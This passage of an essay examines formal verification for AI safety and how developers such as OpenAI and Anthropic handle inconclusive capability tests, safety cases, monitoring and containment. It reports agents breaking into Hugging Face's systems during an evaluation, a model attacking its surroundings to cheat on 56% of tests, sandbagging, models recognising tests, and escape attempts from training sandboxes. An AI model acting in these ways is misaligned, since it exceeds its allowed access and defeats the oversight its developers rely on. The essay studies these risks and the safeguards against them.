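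The first step of the sceptical argument is therefore too demanding if it requires a complete proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1. Methods at levels 6 and 7 would eventually cover every input if they ran forever. At level 8, the developer can also use a formula to calculate how much is still uncovered when the run stops. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough.

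A verifier could leave a property undecided and still reach level 8 or 9 if it measured what it left unresolved. But the result might not be worth much. The level 8 formula concerns the share of the system's possible states, which is a volume, not a probability. At level 9, a verifier that had proven nothing could correctly report that the probability of failure is at most 100%. Partial guarantees help only if the verifier can settle a substantial part of the problem. Wadhwa and colleagues did this for models of up to 70 billion parameters, but only for one prompt at a time and for very short responses.

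A complete proof can also give weak support, because the world model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If a proof covers n steps of operation, and the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the system should satisfy the specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a world model has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, the chance of no error is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. For a system that takes many steps, even this small error rate could weaken the guarantee more than a few unknown verdicts would.

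Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible. The first reply is right, but stating an assumption doesn't make it true. The second is weaker, because an AI system might predict people well without anyone being able to extract its predictions in a form that an expert could audit or a verifier could use.

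They also expect AI to do much of the work, by writing proofs, suggesting specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications differ. Automated proof would mainly help with size. Comparing specifications could expose mistakes, but somebody would still have to decide which one describes the harm correctly.

Another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible, and says that run-time monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The second point is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the world model. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold on the road. If they do not, a backup system takes over with a smaller set of safety requirements.

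### Proofs about outputs and gatekeepers

A developer can avoid much of the problem of model size by proving something about the model's output rather than the model itself. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a language model that translates a program from C to Rust. The specification is that both programs do the same thing and that the Rust version has none of the listed security flaws. The verifier examines only the two programs, so the translator's parameter count doesn't affect the check.

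An unknown verdict then means the developer keeps the old program, and the model can try again. When verifying a network, by contrast, the same query usually stays undecided until somebody spends more time or finds a better method. The strict rule is much less of a burden when a rejected output is easy to replace. If the verifier could prove 20% of the model's proposed translations, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would have an 89% chance of producing at least one proven translation.

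Repeated attempts to pass verification increase the risk from gaps in the specification. If the verifier is sound, no attempt can pass with a false proof, but one may meet the written requirements while doing something they should have ruled out. A capable model searching for any acceptable output would be more likely to find such a gap than a programmer who tried once.

The same approach can protect equipment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a guarantee that would hold whichever AI system placed the order. The machine would refuse any order it couldn't prove was permitted, like the execution gate that refuses forbidden requests from a telephone company's support agent. The proof would cover only the pathogens in the specification, so a machine could still make a new one that nobody had listed.

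The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a related idea, replacing the network with verified code. It reports that an automated method took a toy network trained to add numbers, extracted its algorithm as Python code, and proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. If the proof failed, the developer could discard the code and extract another version. The proof applies to the extracted program, so the developer has to run that program instead of the network or prove that the two always agree. Addition also has an exact specification, unlike most tasks people give to frontier models.

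What this approach can achieve depends on how much work produces outputs that a verifier can check. The commenter who asked about human psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work does. Software is a promising case. Another commenter, who doubts most of the agenda, thinks using AI to secure software is worth keeping. Advice, persuasion and research plans are much harder to check, because their effects depend on what people do with them.

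### Compact proofs and heuristic estimates

Some researchers still want evidence about the model itself, and hope that understanding how it works will shorten proofs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each was trained to pick the largest number from a short list. One way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. The researchers instead used what they knew about the model's internal calculation to bound its errors on many lists at once.

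"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compares 102 proof strategies by the length of each proof and the tightness of its bound. Better explanations of a model gave tighter bounds for proofs of a given length. Each proof gives a lower bound on accuracy, so there is no separate unknown verdict. Anything the explanation fails to cover lowers the bound, and an explanation that covers too little gives a bound too low to be useful.

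The main difficulty they found is that small, patternless errors build up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's margin is 2 but the explanation leaves out 1,000 terms, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01. A proof has to allow for all of them subtracting at once, which would reduce the margin by 10, so the proof fails. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be plus or minus, the total will typically be about 0.3 in size, and the chance of losing the whole margin is below one in a billion.

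Heuristic estimates assume that terms are independent where nobody has found a reason to expect a connection, so the result is an estimate rather than a bound. If 1,000 terms treated as independent all turned negative whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, the model would fail on every prompt containing that phrase, and the estimate would not account for those failures.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two approaches to estimating how often a model produces a particular token when the token is too rare for ordinary sampling to detect. One searches for inputs that make the token more likely, then corrects the estimate for that search. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates to the rare cases. On transformers with one, two and four layers, both did better than ordinary sampling,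 and the search did better than the extrapolation.

Either approach can estimate a failure probability for a property that a verifier could not settle. An assessor should treat this estimate like the confidence calculated for an undecided property and check it against cases where the true rate is known. These experiments used models much smaller than frontier models, so they show that the methods can work but provide little evidence of how accurate the methods would be at frontier scale.

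### When a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability

Developers of frontier models already have to act on inconclusive results, although these come from capability tests instead of proofs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for systems with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity, and during development as well for systems with "Critical" capability.

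OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its conclusion on several days of internal evaluations and on expert opinion. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

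OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary on 18 August. By then the company had also paused some training for two weeks, but it had another reason to do so. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not all of the pauses can therefore count as a response to the doubt about Astra.

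More testing settled the question 25 days after the first announcement, and OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen some of these in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones, during which the model found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also took control of a computer through a hardened browser. OpenAI planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities.

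The feared capability was real in this case, but a single case is little evidence of how often that happens. OpenAI raised the possibility because Astra had already performed strongly, whereas an unknown verdict can occur without any such warning sign.

Capability tests also have no equivalent of a sound proof. A successful attack shows that the model has the capability, but a failed one may only mean that the testers used the wrong instructions or gave up too soon. No number of failed attempts can rule a capability out, so a developer who applied the strict rule would have to treat every model as Critical, even a very weak one. In practice, someone has to judge how strong the results must be before the doubt counts, and the safety case needs to include that judgement.

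The model may even underperform on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. In a hypothetical scenario for a 2024 sketch of safety cases, Anthropic assumes that the developers can't rule out a catastrophic capability or the model's ability to sandbag the tests for it. More tests of the same kind might then add little evidence. Sandbagging can't mislead a sound verifier, because the verifier calculates from the network's weights and does not rely on the network's behavior in a test.

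Anthropic has followed a similar rule in practice. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" protections, although it had not determined that the model needed them. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give significant help to people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, relays Anthropic's statement that it later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, independently of any security incidents. That statement does not show that the delay was a response to an inconclusive evaluation.

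OpenAI treats unresolved alerts during training similarly. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated monitors pass likely violations of critical security boundaries to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This resembles a verifier's time limit combined with the strict rule. It works because pausing is safe and reversible. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

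OpenAI has since proposed that all developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model exceeds an agreed capability limit. InfoCom reports that the company wants to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore exceed a limit without its perplexity score reflecting this, and its developer would never have to demonstrate safeguards.

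### What OpenAI's safety cases rest on

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the wider debate is also young.

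OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines, as described by 卜 in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, do not involve formal proof. The technical evidence concerns training the model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. Developers review training data, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

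The guidelines include something close to a search for defeaters. A member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must begin a prepared process for pausing all training that depends on the argument. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use inside or outside the company.

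This kind of case relies mostly on tests. For example, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible cybersecurity tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. If there were 100 independent tests, the 3/n rule would put Astra's rate below about 3% at 95% confidence, but only for situations like those in the tests. If a model behaved well because it recognised the test, the rule would not limit how often it might cheat elsewhere.

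By November 2026 OpenAI was using safety cases in its development process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the training environment. Because the company cannot show that the model will always behave well, it restricts what the model can do while it runs.

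Containment is also where formal verification could contribute most directly to such a safety case. The failure of today's strongest models to escape is only limited evidence that a stronger one would fail too. A proof that the isolation software blocks every unauthorised connection would apply to any model that could act only through that software, and would not become harder as models grew. If a check stayed unproved, engineers could use the usual remedies for ordinary software or remove the feature that caused the difficulty. The proof would still depend on the hardware behaving as specified, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.
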